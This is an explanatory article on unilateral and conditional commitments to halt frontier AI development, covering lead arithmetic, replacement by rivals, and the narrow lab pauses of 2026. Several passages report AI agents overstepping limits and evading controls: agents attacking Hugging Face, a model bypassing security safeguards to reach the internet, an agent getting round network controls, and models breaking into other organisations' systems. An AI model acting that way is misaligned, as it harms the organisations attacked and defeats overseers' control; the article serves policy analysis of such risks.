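# Unilateral and Conditional Commitments to Halt Frontier AI Development

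## What a halt is and what it can depend on

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. Under its proposal, the stop would be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and governments would impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly. The letter gathered 31,810 signatures, but no laboratory stopped. *Pause Advocacy*, an online overview of such campaigns, lists it as "Ignored by labs".

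Within about a week of the Future of Life Institute publishing its open letter, Mallows pointed out in *A six month pause on new artificial intelligence won’t stop the race* that nobody from OpenAI had signed it, nor had the top executives of Microsoft or Google DeepMind. He argued that a company that complied risked falling irreversibly behind competitors that ignored the letter or paid it lip service. The institute saw the same pressure, but said in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the laboratories would probably like a pause themselves and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure to go on. Both sides therefore assumed that each laboratory's willingness to stop depended on what the others did, but the letter gave no laboratory a way to make its own halt conditional on another's.

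A developer or state that considers frontier AI too dangerous can stop development on its own or promise to stop if its rivals stop too. Each option has several versions, and much of the disagreement about them arises because people use the same words for different promises.

A *frontier developer* is a company or state programme that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A *halt* is a stop to the work that makes frontier models more capable. *Pacing* means slowing capability gains without stopping them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress, only taking enough time to make models safe and to let outside evaluators confirm it. A joint statement of July 2026, signed by Amodei and other industry figures, asked for the ability to brake if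 necessary but not for a stop or a pause, The Decoder reported. Commentators often miss this distinction. The Tribune's comment on Amodei's essay, *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving*, wrongly calls his proposal a pause.

A *commitment* is a promise about future conduct that others can hold the maker to. It differs from a plan, which the maker can change without breaking a promise. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' safety practices, advises laboratories to explain their plans for various situations but to keep those plans distinct from binding commitments.

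### Why a developer needs a halting rule

Suppose a developer will accept at most a probability *r\** of causing a catastrophe, and estimates that its next step has a probability *r* of causing one. If *r* exceeds *r\**, the developer can add safeguards until *r* falls to the limit, raise the limit, or stop. Raising the limit is the easiest option for a company under commercial pressure. A halting rule is a decision, made before the company is under that pressure, to stop if safeguards can't reduce the risk enough.

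Senior people in the industry think this point may be near. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". (Alignment means making a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers intend.) His statement is about maximum speed, so it supports pacing more directly than a halt.

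Amodei comes closer to a halting rule but doesn't quite give one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and adds in a parenthesis that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the promise lacks a mechanism, since he found no explanation of how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong and then act on the discovery. The criticism seems fair, because without a test, a threshold or a designated decision-maker, an outsider could never show that the company had broken a promise to stop if its beliefs changed.

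### Where work can stop

Developers build and use a frontier model in stages, and work can stop at any of them. In *pretraining*, the long first stage, the model learns from a very large body of text and other data. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens behaviour that succeeds. *Internal use* begins when the developer's own staff and systems use the model, often for research towards the model's successor. *Release* gives customers access.

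The 2023 letter concerned only training. The Future of Life Institute explained that it was not asking for AI research in general to end or for systems already on the market to be withdrawn. In the same week, the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, which would have allowed training to continue. The 2026 halts also differed in which activity they stopped. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, while Anthropic's delay in November applied to the pretraining of its next model.

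The stage at which a developer halts can matter more than how long the halt lasts. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) compares two measures using a simulation model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while all other research continued pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Waiting 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research, throughout the period of rapid automation, delayed the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These estimates come from one group's model and have wide uncertainty, and they compare a single delay with a wait that recurs for every model. The small effect of the pretraining delay is still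 plausible, because researchers can keep improving their methods while the run is on hold and recover most of the lost time when it begins.

So saying that a company "has paused" means little unless we know which work has stopped. What would end the halt also matters. The 2023 letter set a minimum period. In a September 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support.

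### Whom the promise binds and what activates it

Most halting commitments can be classified by whether they bind one party or several and by what activates them. The trigger may be a finding about what a model can do or the conduct of rivals, or the commitment may apply without any trigger.

A *unilateral commitment* binds its maker whatever rivals do. A *conditional commitment* takes effect only if named others act in a stated way, which for a halt means halting too. Some writers also call a promise conditional when it depends on what a model can do. Calling that kind of condition a *capability trigger* avoids the confusion.

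The simplest promise to halt has no further conditions and takes effect at once. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until at least January 2027 to deal with safety and security concerns, and that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet. Neither company made its delay depend on a rival. Some campaigners want developers to go much further, under the slogan "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", or SURA. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) defends SURA against the writer Scott Alexander, who supports a global pause but objects to advocacy aimed mainly at getting single developers to stop.

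The 2023 letter also belongs here, although it would have bound several parties. Its reference to GPT-4 defined which training runs had to stop. The reference was not a condition for starting the halt, which the institute wanted to begin immediately.

With a **capability trigger**, a developer promises in advance to take a specific action if a model gains a specific capability. This is usually called an *if-then commitment*. For example, a developer might promise that if a model completes 80% of the steps needed to copy itself onto new machines, the developer will train nothing stronger until it can show that the danger is under control. AI Lab Watch recommends such promises because people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on what to do if particular warning signs appear. One of its examples, which no laboratory had adopted when AI Lab Watch wrote, is to stop deploying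 any model that has demonstrably tried to escape.

Anthropic's 14-day wait has this form. According to Lotz, after training each model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait two weeks before using it in research aimed at making future models more capable. This is a very small stop, limited to one kind of internal use, and Amodei presents it as an experiment. He has also suggested checkpoints. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that a developer whose model reached a set level of capability would have to show that the model was safe in specified respects before developing it further or releasing it to customers. A checkpoint is a form of pacing unless developers cannot produce the evidence, in which case it becomes a halt.

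A capability trigger can bind several developers at once. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails the tests, its developer pauses certain research and development. The other developers are told and pause related work too, even if their own models have passed. Under the scheme, developers can resume only after they have analysed the capability and taken adequate precautions.

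The main argument for waiting for a trigger is that a later halt is more useful, because researchers then have more capable models to study and the evidence of danger may persuade more people. Amodei objected to the 2023 letter on these grounds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that the models of that time could barely act in the world or deceive anyone, and that studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. A trigger also doesn't require anyone to give up what they are already doing, so it is easier to accept. But a halt that depends on a trigger has more parts that a developer can manipulate, and the tests may miss the capability or find it too late. Developers also can only test a model that exists. A trigger based on such tests can prevent the next training run, or the use and release of the present model, but someone could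 still steal or misuse the model that set it off.

**Rivals' conduct.** Some measures would do good if every frontier laboratory took them, but would be ineffective and a burden for a laboratory that took them alone. For these, AI Lab Watch proposes that a laboratory commit to act if it gets assurance that all the others will, and that it explain what would count as assurance. The protest group Stop the AI Race makes the same demand. Robin Sloan, who marched with the group in San Francisco, quotes its call for every major AI lab chief executive to commit publicly to pausing frontier development "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same". *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* (Trazzi, 2026) announced a march with this demand for March 2026, after Anthropic had removed a commitment to pause from its policy.

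At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. He replied, "I think so," according to Robert Wright's account, which the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces. His answer to this hypothetical question did not commit his company to anything, and he has since left that position, as The Tribune noted in September.

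Employees could make conditional promises too. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* contains a draft pledge under which each signer would stop working on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees from each frontier laboratory signed. The pledge would bind no one until then, which makes it an assurance contract.

| What activates the promise | One party | Several parties |
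|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | Anthropic's delay of pretraining until at least January 2027, reported by Lotz (in force) | The Future of Life Institute's six-month training halt (proposed, no laboratory joined) |
| A capability trigger | Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps with capabilities research (adopted as an experiment) | The scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (proposed) |
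| Rivals' conduct | Hassabis's answer at Davos (a spoken opinion, not company policy) | The employee pledge with N signers at each laboratory (proposed) |

Everything in the right-hand column is a proposal. The two measures that a developer has actually adopted bind one company, and both are short.

The classification also shows which objections apply to which promise. Fortune (2026) reported that experts say no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. This objection applies to the promises in the left-hand column, and most strongly to those in the first two rows. Amodei gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and safe development is possible. Only the first no longer applies if every relevant party stops. Mowshowitz has therefore asked him whether he would want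 an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would, the obstacle is coordination. Otherwise, his other two reasons are enough for him to oppose a pause, whatever rivals promise.

### "We stop if they stop" and "we may continue if they continue"

A developer can promise "we will stop if our rivals stop" or "we will stop, but we may continue if our rivals continue". Under either promise, the developer must stop if its rivals have stopped and may work if they are working. The promises differ in their starting point. If nobody moves first, developers that made the first promise keep working, while those that made the second stay stopped.

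Suppose two developers are both still working and are both convinced that their models have become too dangerous. If each has promised to stop once the other has stopped, neither condition is ever met, and both can keep working indefinitely without breaking their promises. If each has instead promised to stop immediately and to resume only if the other is still working after, say, thirty days, both stop on the first day. After thirty days, each finds the other idle, so neither may resume.

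If A has made the second kind of promise and B the first, A's stop satisfies B's condition, so B also stops and the halt continues. If B has promised nothing and keeps working, A resumes after thirty days, having lost a month of development.

Lifland recommends a sequence of this kind for the United States. It should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American development should resume only if the negotiations fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it can without losing.

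Whether the exception has this effect depends on its wording. Suppose A's promise lets it continue whenever a rival is continuing, without stopping first. If B is still working when A reaches its limit, A may carry on at once. B may then cite A's work as grounds to continue too, which is the same result as "we stop if they stop." The promise changes the outcome only if it requires the developer to actually stop before it may consider what its rivals are doing.

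The first promise works better if a developer makes its stop depend on its rivals' promises to stop instead of on their having already stopped. If two developers promise this, each meets the other's condition, and both can stop on the same day without either having to go first. The question to Hassabis had this form, since it concerned companies that were willing to pause, not companies that had paused. However, each developer has to trust the other's promise before seeing whether the other keeps it. A developer that stops first doesn't need its rivals to trust a promise, but it loses time if nobody follows.

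## What happens when one developer stops alone

When a developer stops on its own, its rivals may do the work it has given up. *Replacement* is the extent to which they do so. If replacement is complete, another developer builds the next dangerous model instead. Most objections to stopping alone are versions of this argument, and their strength depends mainly on how far ahead the developer is and how its rivals react.

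### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose the leading developer is L months ahead of its nearest follower and both advance at the same speed. If the leader now halts for T months, it will reach some new capability T months later than it would have, while the follower will still reach it L months after the leader's original date. The capability arrives when the first of them reaches it, so the halt delays it by the smaller of T and L.

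Suppose the leader's lead, L, is three months, and it would otherwise reach the capability on 1 June. If the leader halts for six weeks, it reaches the capability in mid-July, still first but with a lead of only six weeks. If it halts for twelve months, the follower reaches the capability on 1 September, so the last nine months of the halt add no further delay. The leader is nine months behind when it resumes work.

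Here, T is the progress the developer loses, which may be much less than the length of the pause it announces. During Anthropic's delay of pretraining, for example, smaller research projects continue, and Amodei acknowledges that they will recover part of the lost time, though by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). In Lifland's simulation, described above, a six-week delay of this kind pushed back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. If that is roughly right, Anthropic's delay has used up very little of its lead and given the world very little extra time.

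### How large the leads are

Amodei estimates in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that US frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If one American company stops alone, the gap between US developers is the relevant one, because the company closest behind it is also American. The gap with China would be the relevant one only if all the American developers stopped together.

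There are more estimates of the gap with China. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In June 2026 David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Stanford University's AI Index suggests that Chinese models have nearly caught up in quality. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* gives the index's figure for the performance gap as 2.7%, which can't be converted directly into months.

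Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also close behind. Drawing on Epoch AI's work, Shayne Longpre, a doctoral researcher at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that they trail the best closed models by about three to six months. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this gap and the gap with China overlap.

The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two ways to measure a gap: how long ago the frontier was where the laggard is now, and how long the laggard will need to reach today's frontier. Most published figures measure the first, which requires only past results. How long a leading developer would stay ahead after halting depends on the second, which has to be forecast.

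The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the raw American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Release dates can understate the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the measured American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, while there is evidence that Chinese laboratories rush theirs out. This secrecy also makes it hard for an American developer to know how far ahead it is of its domestic competitors.

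### When followers change speed

The AI Futures Project's two figures differ because followers advance partly by using others' work. One way is *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on another model's outputs. In testimony to the US Senate's judiciary committee, Toner (2026) described Anthropic's report of what it judged to be distillation attempts by three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, involving more than 24,000 accounts and over 16 million interactions. Followers also learn from published research and buy training data that has become cheaper since the leader bought it. ChinaTalk calls all of this *drafting*, after the way cyclists save effort by riding close behind one another.

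ChinaTalk estimates that distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, shortens China's lag behind the leading American laboratories by about six and a half months. Those laboratories have about sixteen times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculates that this advantage should produce a lead of about thirteen months. Subtracting the effect of distillation leaves a gap close to the one Epoch AI observes. The estimate rests on little evidence, including experiments that DeepSeek published on distilling its own R1 model. If it is roughly right, a follower slows considerably once it has nothing new to copy.

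This would probably happen to a lesser degree if only one company stopped. ChinaTalk and the AI Futures Project both consider a slowdown of the whole American industry. If a single company halts, Chinese developers can keep copying from the others, and the other American developers never depended on distillation to the same extent. Copying may also be getting harder. Anthropic says its early evidence suggests that hiding its models' full reasoning, together with other safeguards, has reduced the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, although it expects attackers to find ways around this. If the safeguards hold, a halt would take less away from followers because they already have less to copy.

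The effect also depends on the stage at which the leader stops. A leader that stops training but keeps selling its newest model still gives followers something to copy until they catch up with that model, while a leader that holds back a finished model gives them nothing new. According to ChinaTalk, longer waits before release would therefore probably preserve America's true lead and might even widen it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a think tank, describes the reverse case, in which Chinese developers lock in gains by distilling each new generation of American models. But a wait before release does not slow the leader's own progress, so it is a poor way to gain time if the danger comes from what the leader does with the model internally.

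A halt can also speed followers up. Customers who want the strongest model may switch to a rival, and researchers who want to train one may change employers. According to Amodei's account in Constantin (2026), *I take responsibility*, rivals already point to Anthropic's strict biological safeguards when competing with it for customers. ChinaTalk doubts that revenue lost by American laboratories would necessarily go to Chinese ones, but another American laboratory is a much closer substitute. A halt might also attract staff. Amodei says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for, and a halt would be a conspicuous example.

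The table shows how much the follower's reaction matters if the leader starts three months ahead. Gaps are in months of progress at the leader's former speed.

| Follower's speed after the leader stops | Leader's remaining lead after a six-week halt | Time the follower needs to draw level during a longer halt | Follower's lead after a twelve-month halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the former speed | 2¼ months | 6 months | 3 months |
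| Unchanged | 1½ months | 3 months | 9 months |
| One and a half times the former speed | ¾ month | 2 months | 15 months |

In the last row, a long halt can eventually bring capabilities forward. A capability that the leader would have reached in six months still arrives in six months, and later ones arrive earlier than they would have without the halt. This requires the follower to become permanently faster than the leader was before the halt, which seems an extreme result of one company's withdrawal. The first row isn't very likely either if other companies remain for the follower to copy. For a lone American halt, something near the middle row is a reasonable starting assumption.

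### The comparison with carbon leakage

Climate economists call a similar problem *carbon leakage*. When one country cuts its emissions, others may emit more, for instance because the country's lower demand makes fuel cheaper or because factories move abroad. If a country cuts 100 tonnes and the rest of the world adds 20 in response, the leakage rate is 20%.

In *Global Environmental Problems* (1991), the economist Michael Hoel analysed a country that unilaterally cuts its emissions by more than its own interest requires. If countries act separately, the others respond by emitting somewhat more, which offsets part of the cut. If they are about to negotiate, committing early weakens the country's bargaining position, and total emissions can end up higher than if it had saved the cut to offer in the talks. A developer that halts before asking its rivals for anything takes a comparable risk.

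Computing power resembles fuel in this comparison because a developer that stops training and gives up its rented chips makes them available to rivals. But it could also keep them. The AI Futures Project expects companies under a restriction to use the capacity to serve customers or do safety research, and in either case competitors could not use those chips.

Emissions add up, so a unilateral cut does some good as long as leakage stays below 100%. The analogy fails for AI because the date on which a capability first appears depends only on which developer reaches it first. The leader's halt keeps delaying that date only until the follower catches up, and from then on the date depends on the follower. Applying a typical leakage rate to AI would suggest that every month of a long halt does a little good, which overestimates what the later months achieve.

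### When a lone halt raises the risk

A delay is valuable if it gives people time to make the next models safer. But if the leading developer halts for longer than its lead, a competitor moves ahead. The halt then raises the total risk if the competitor is less careful and the added risk outweighs the benefit of the delay.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives a hypothetical example in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Building superintelligence carries a 50% chance of extinction if you do it and your competitor does not, and a 60% chance if your competitor does it first. If the leader is three months ahead, as before, and halts for a year, the competitor gets there first and the risk rises by ten percentage points, before counting any benefit from the delay. Superintelligence would arrive three months later than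 it otherwise would have, and that delay would have to reduce the risk by more than ten points, or more than three points a month, to make up for the increase. A six-week halt avoids this increase because the leader still gets there first.

Carlsmith concludes that in an ideal halt that everyone observes, further delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. The lone developer in the example needs to lower the risk at a rate of 40 points a year, because it also has to compensate for the less careful company that takes its place.

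This calculation assumes that only the first system matters. Carlsmith also mentions that one developer's safety efforts might fail independently of another's. Suppose that both developers will build their systems if neither stops, and that each system separately has its 50% or 60% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is then 80%. If the leader drops out, it falls to 60%, however long the halt lasts and even though the remaining developer is the more dangerous one. The effect of stopping alone therefore depends heavily on whether the first powerful system would prevent later ones from doing harm. People who think the winner of the race will control what follows have a reason to care who wins, but if each new system adds a further chance of disaster, having one fewer developer reduces the risk.

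It is also hard to show that the follower is less careful. The best evidence is a warning from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that people who distil a model can reproduce its capabilities without its safety measures. Anthropic also argues that if China overtook the United States, authoritarian governments would shape the rules for AI and use the best models for repression at scale. Neither is much evidence about the American company next in line. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. This record gives outsiders little basis for ranking the developers by how careful they are, though each may believe it is the careful one.

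### The case for stopping anyway

Some arguments for stopping do not depend on what rivals do. Carlsmith describes "dropping out of the race" as stopping even when this means falling behind. A developer might do this because it considers it unacceptable to be the one that destroys humanity, even if somebody else will do it anyway. Bernard Williams discussed a similar refusal in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). In his example, George, a chemist who badly needs work, can have a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job. Williams thought that George has a responsibility for his own actions that a comparison of outcomes leaves out.

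The obvious reply is that the people whom the weapons kill gain nothing from George's refusal. Carlsmith similarly points out that when one AI developer leaves the race because of the danger, the others go on creating it. This is a serious objection to anyone who stops in order to make the world safer. It doesn't refute someone who thinks certain acts are wrong whatever others do, since that person never claimed that refusing would prevent the outcome. The two sides disagree about whether the near-certainty of being replaced can make an otherwise gravely wrong act permissible. Most people do not accept that excuse from an individual who helps with a killing, although many accept something like it from a soldier or an arms manufacturer.

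A related argument is that a developer should adopt the policy it would want every developer in its position to adopt. If each developer continues because it expects the others to, each gives the others an excuse to continue. But a developer could also want everyone to adopt the policy "stop if the others stop", so the argument does not automatically favour an unconditional halt. It does count against waiting for another developer to stop first, because if they all wait, none of them will stop.

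Stopping alone can make a developer's warning about AI more credible, because a company that didn't believe the warning would have little reason to give up revenue or a lead. A statement alone is easier to dismiss, since a company might also call AI dangerous to make its product seem powerful. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a fictional scenario on the forum LessWrong, builds a story on this idea. In a discussion of the scenario, one contributor imagines a halt that costs the company perhaps $2 billion of its valuation a day.

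The signal works only if the halt is a real sacrifice and observers can see that it is. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% when Amodei announced the pretraining delay on 30 November, WPXI reported. Part of the rise may have been unrelated to the announcement. The blog Tech Trenches points out that the index provider MSCI added the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy them. Even so, investors evidently didn't regard the delay as a serious sacrifice.

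Rivals may also suspect a commercial motive. After Amodei's essay in September, Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* quoted Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese researcher who once worked with him, as saying that technology companies have an incentive to present AI as dangerous because this raises their valuations. Amodei had also used the essay to call for restrictions on China, which he said would widen America's lead, so a Chinese developer could reasonably doubt that he mainly wanted everyone to be safe. A longer halt that plainly cost the company money, without demands that would hurt its competitors, would be more persuasive.

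Carlsmith's other form of lone restraint is "burning a lead", in which a developer that is ahead uses some of its advantage to work on safety and resumes before anyone overtakes it. The replacement argument is weakest here because the developer stays ahead. But it may not have much time to use, particularly if every developer is racing to gain a lead that it can burn later. A developer that overestimates its lead may also drop out of the race unintentionally.

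A developer that stops alone could use some of the time to protect its lead. The AI Futures Project notes that American companies are far from able to keep out a state's intelligence services, so China might obtain a superhuman model soon after an American company had built one. On this argument, a developer that slows its research while it improves its security could have a larger lead when it matters most. Anthropic said it delayed in November partly to protect its model weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to copy. According to Mynavi News, it has begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for training and running especially sensitive models. If these measures work, the delay harms the developer's lead less than the time lost to followers would suggest.

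**Setting an example.** Amodei's strategy for Anthropic, which he calls a "race to the top", is to show that responsible practices are possible and let competition for staff and customers spread them. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then usually take more interest in that practice. In September, for example, Anthropic unilaterally committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly called this a "great idea" and said his company would follow, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*.

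Admitting evaluators, however, is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work, and it doesn't put a company behind its competitors. Amodei says leading by example works better for the leading company, though he thinks it still works to some extent for others. That makes it harder to spread a halt this way, because the longer a developer stops, the more of its lead it loses. Zvi Mowshowitz objects that to lead by example, Anthropic must also race to build more powerful models, which draws others into the race. He thinks this is a bad bargain because he considers the safety practices at Anthropic's "top" still badly inadequate. These points favour a short halt over a long one as an example, because a short halt leaves the developer in a position to be imitated, but they aren't evidence of whether rivals will copy it.

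### The lone pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both paused parts of their work in 2026 without making the pauses conditional on a rival's actions. These pauses were narrow, and most were short. In mid-September, just after the two companies' chief executives had called for a slowdown, Martin wrote in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that neither company wanted to slow down alone without some assurance that the other would not take advantage.

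| When | What stopped | Stated reason | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: general release of its Mythos-class models | Danger of cyberattacks | Release in June, with stronger safeguards |
| August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning meant for deployment, and its largest planned frontier run | Safety after its agents attacked Hugging Face | Two weeks for the first, 28 August for the second |
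| August | Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Improving alignment and security | After several weeks, for the training environments |
| September | OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | An agent got round network controls | When OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards |
| 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour | KTVU reports none |
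| November to January 2027 | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | Better security and alignment | January at the earliest |

#### Mythos

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February. On 7 April it published a report on their capabilities but gave access only to selected partners working on cyber defence. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Mythos* that the model could find previously unknown flaws in nearly all important software, so a public release would have let attackers exploit them before anyone could fix them. According to Constantin, Amodei later said that the wait had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

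R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* argues that a shortage of computing power probably influenced the decision alongside safety, since AI companies were reserving scarce capacity for their most valuable customers. If so, Anthropic gave up less by waiting than it appeared to, and the wait was a weaker signal. Anthropic also paused only the release, and could use Mythos internally throughout those four months.

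#### The summer and autumn pauses

The next stops followed security incidents. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. It wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also held back its largest planned frontier run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Pausing some of these environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks, removes one source of risk while other training continues.

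OpenAI's September pause was wider. On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed the controls on its network access and sent queries to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported that month. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It gave no date for resuming but said it first had to be confident that it had additional safeguards.

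OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU dates the decision to 28 September and reports that the company's own researchers had raised safety concerns. OpenAI said it had to balance the new model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. The decision kept a finished model from customers, as with Mythos, but did not by itself prevent OpenAI from training another.

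#### Anthropic's November delay

Anthropic postponed pretraining from November to January to hold itself to a higher standard, not because of any incident, according to Amodei. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. In the months before the decision, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) teams, and it was moving more than a hundred others, Mynavi News reports. Those transfers may matter more than the postponement, since they take people away from the research that would otherwise make up for the delay.

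Anthropic waits 14 days before allowing a new frontier model to help with capabilities research. During that time, its staff may use the model for security and safety research if the company has confirmed that it is safe to use internally. Anthropic also put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

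Tech Trenches is sceptical of this. Anthropic had already listed the pretraining delay as a business risk in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October. The company also released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two further models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Outsiders cannot independently confirm the original schedule. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, the blog believes that Anthropic did postpone something. Its criticism shows that customers gave up little during these months, but a delay in pretraining would affect later products, so the November releases do not prove that the delay was empty.

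### What rivals did meanwhile

Other developers kept releasing models. Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April, the day after Anthropic announced that it was withholding Mythos. R&D World reported that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranked Muse Spark fourth on its general index. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says that the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* reports that Chinese developers released 16 models in one month while Amodei was urging the industry to slow down. A DeepSeek engineer rejected Amodei's proposal, it adds, because the engineer did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable.

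These releases show that rivals did not stop, but they do not prove replacement. Meta can't have trained Muse Spark in a day, and Google must have started work on Gemini 4 well before Anthropic disclosed its delay in October. Replacement here means that a rival did something it would not otherwise have done, such as bringing forward a training run, or that it reached a capability first because the leader had stopped. Detecting this would require comparing the rivals' plans before and after the pause, but companies do not publish those plans.

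The Mythos case comes closest to measuring how quickly a follower catches up. Constantin reports that in October Anthropic said GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. This was about eight months after Anthropic first had the capability and four months after its general release. The lag fits the usual estimates of how far Chinese developers trail. However, it is unclear whether the restricted release slowed GLM's developers by denying them a model to copy, or whether they would have reached the same level in October anyway.

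The other cases are even harder to interpret. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused in August, and OpenAI paused again in September shortly before Anthropic delayed pretraining, so neither can be compared with a rival that kept working steadily. The pauses were also short compared with the leads. A developer that is three months ahead and stops for two weeks is still ahead, even if its rivals would replace all of its work in the long run. Fortune's experts said that no company could credibly slow down alone, which was too broad if they meant any slowdown at all. But nothing that happened in 2026 contradicts them about a halt long enough for a competitor to take over the frontier.

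Anthropic's delay could become the first real test of stopping alone. If the company isn't satisfied in January and extends the delay into the spring, it will approach or exceed the usual gap of a few months between American developers. Google and OpenAI could then overtake Anthropic, which would have to decide whether its standard for starting the next training run still applied once it had lost the lead.

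## Free-riding and the incentive to keep going

When one developer stops alone, its rivals may win its customers and overtake its models. They also face a lower risk of catastrophe, because one fewer developer is doing dangerous work. A rival that benefits from this lower risk while continuing to develop is *free-riding*.

Free-riding becomes a problem when a lone halt lowers the risk, because other developers then benefit without halting themselves. The more of the halted work they replace, the smaller that benefit is. If they replace all of it, the risk doesn't fall and there is nothing to free-ride on.

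### Shared safety and private gains

Economists call something a *public good* if its supplier can't exclude anyone from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. A lower risk of global catastrophe has both properties. If Anthropic's halt makes a catastrophe less likely, everyone is safer, including Google's shareholders, whether or not they gave anything up. But the revenue and influence from having the best model go mostly to its developer.

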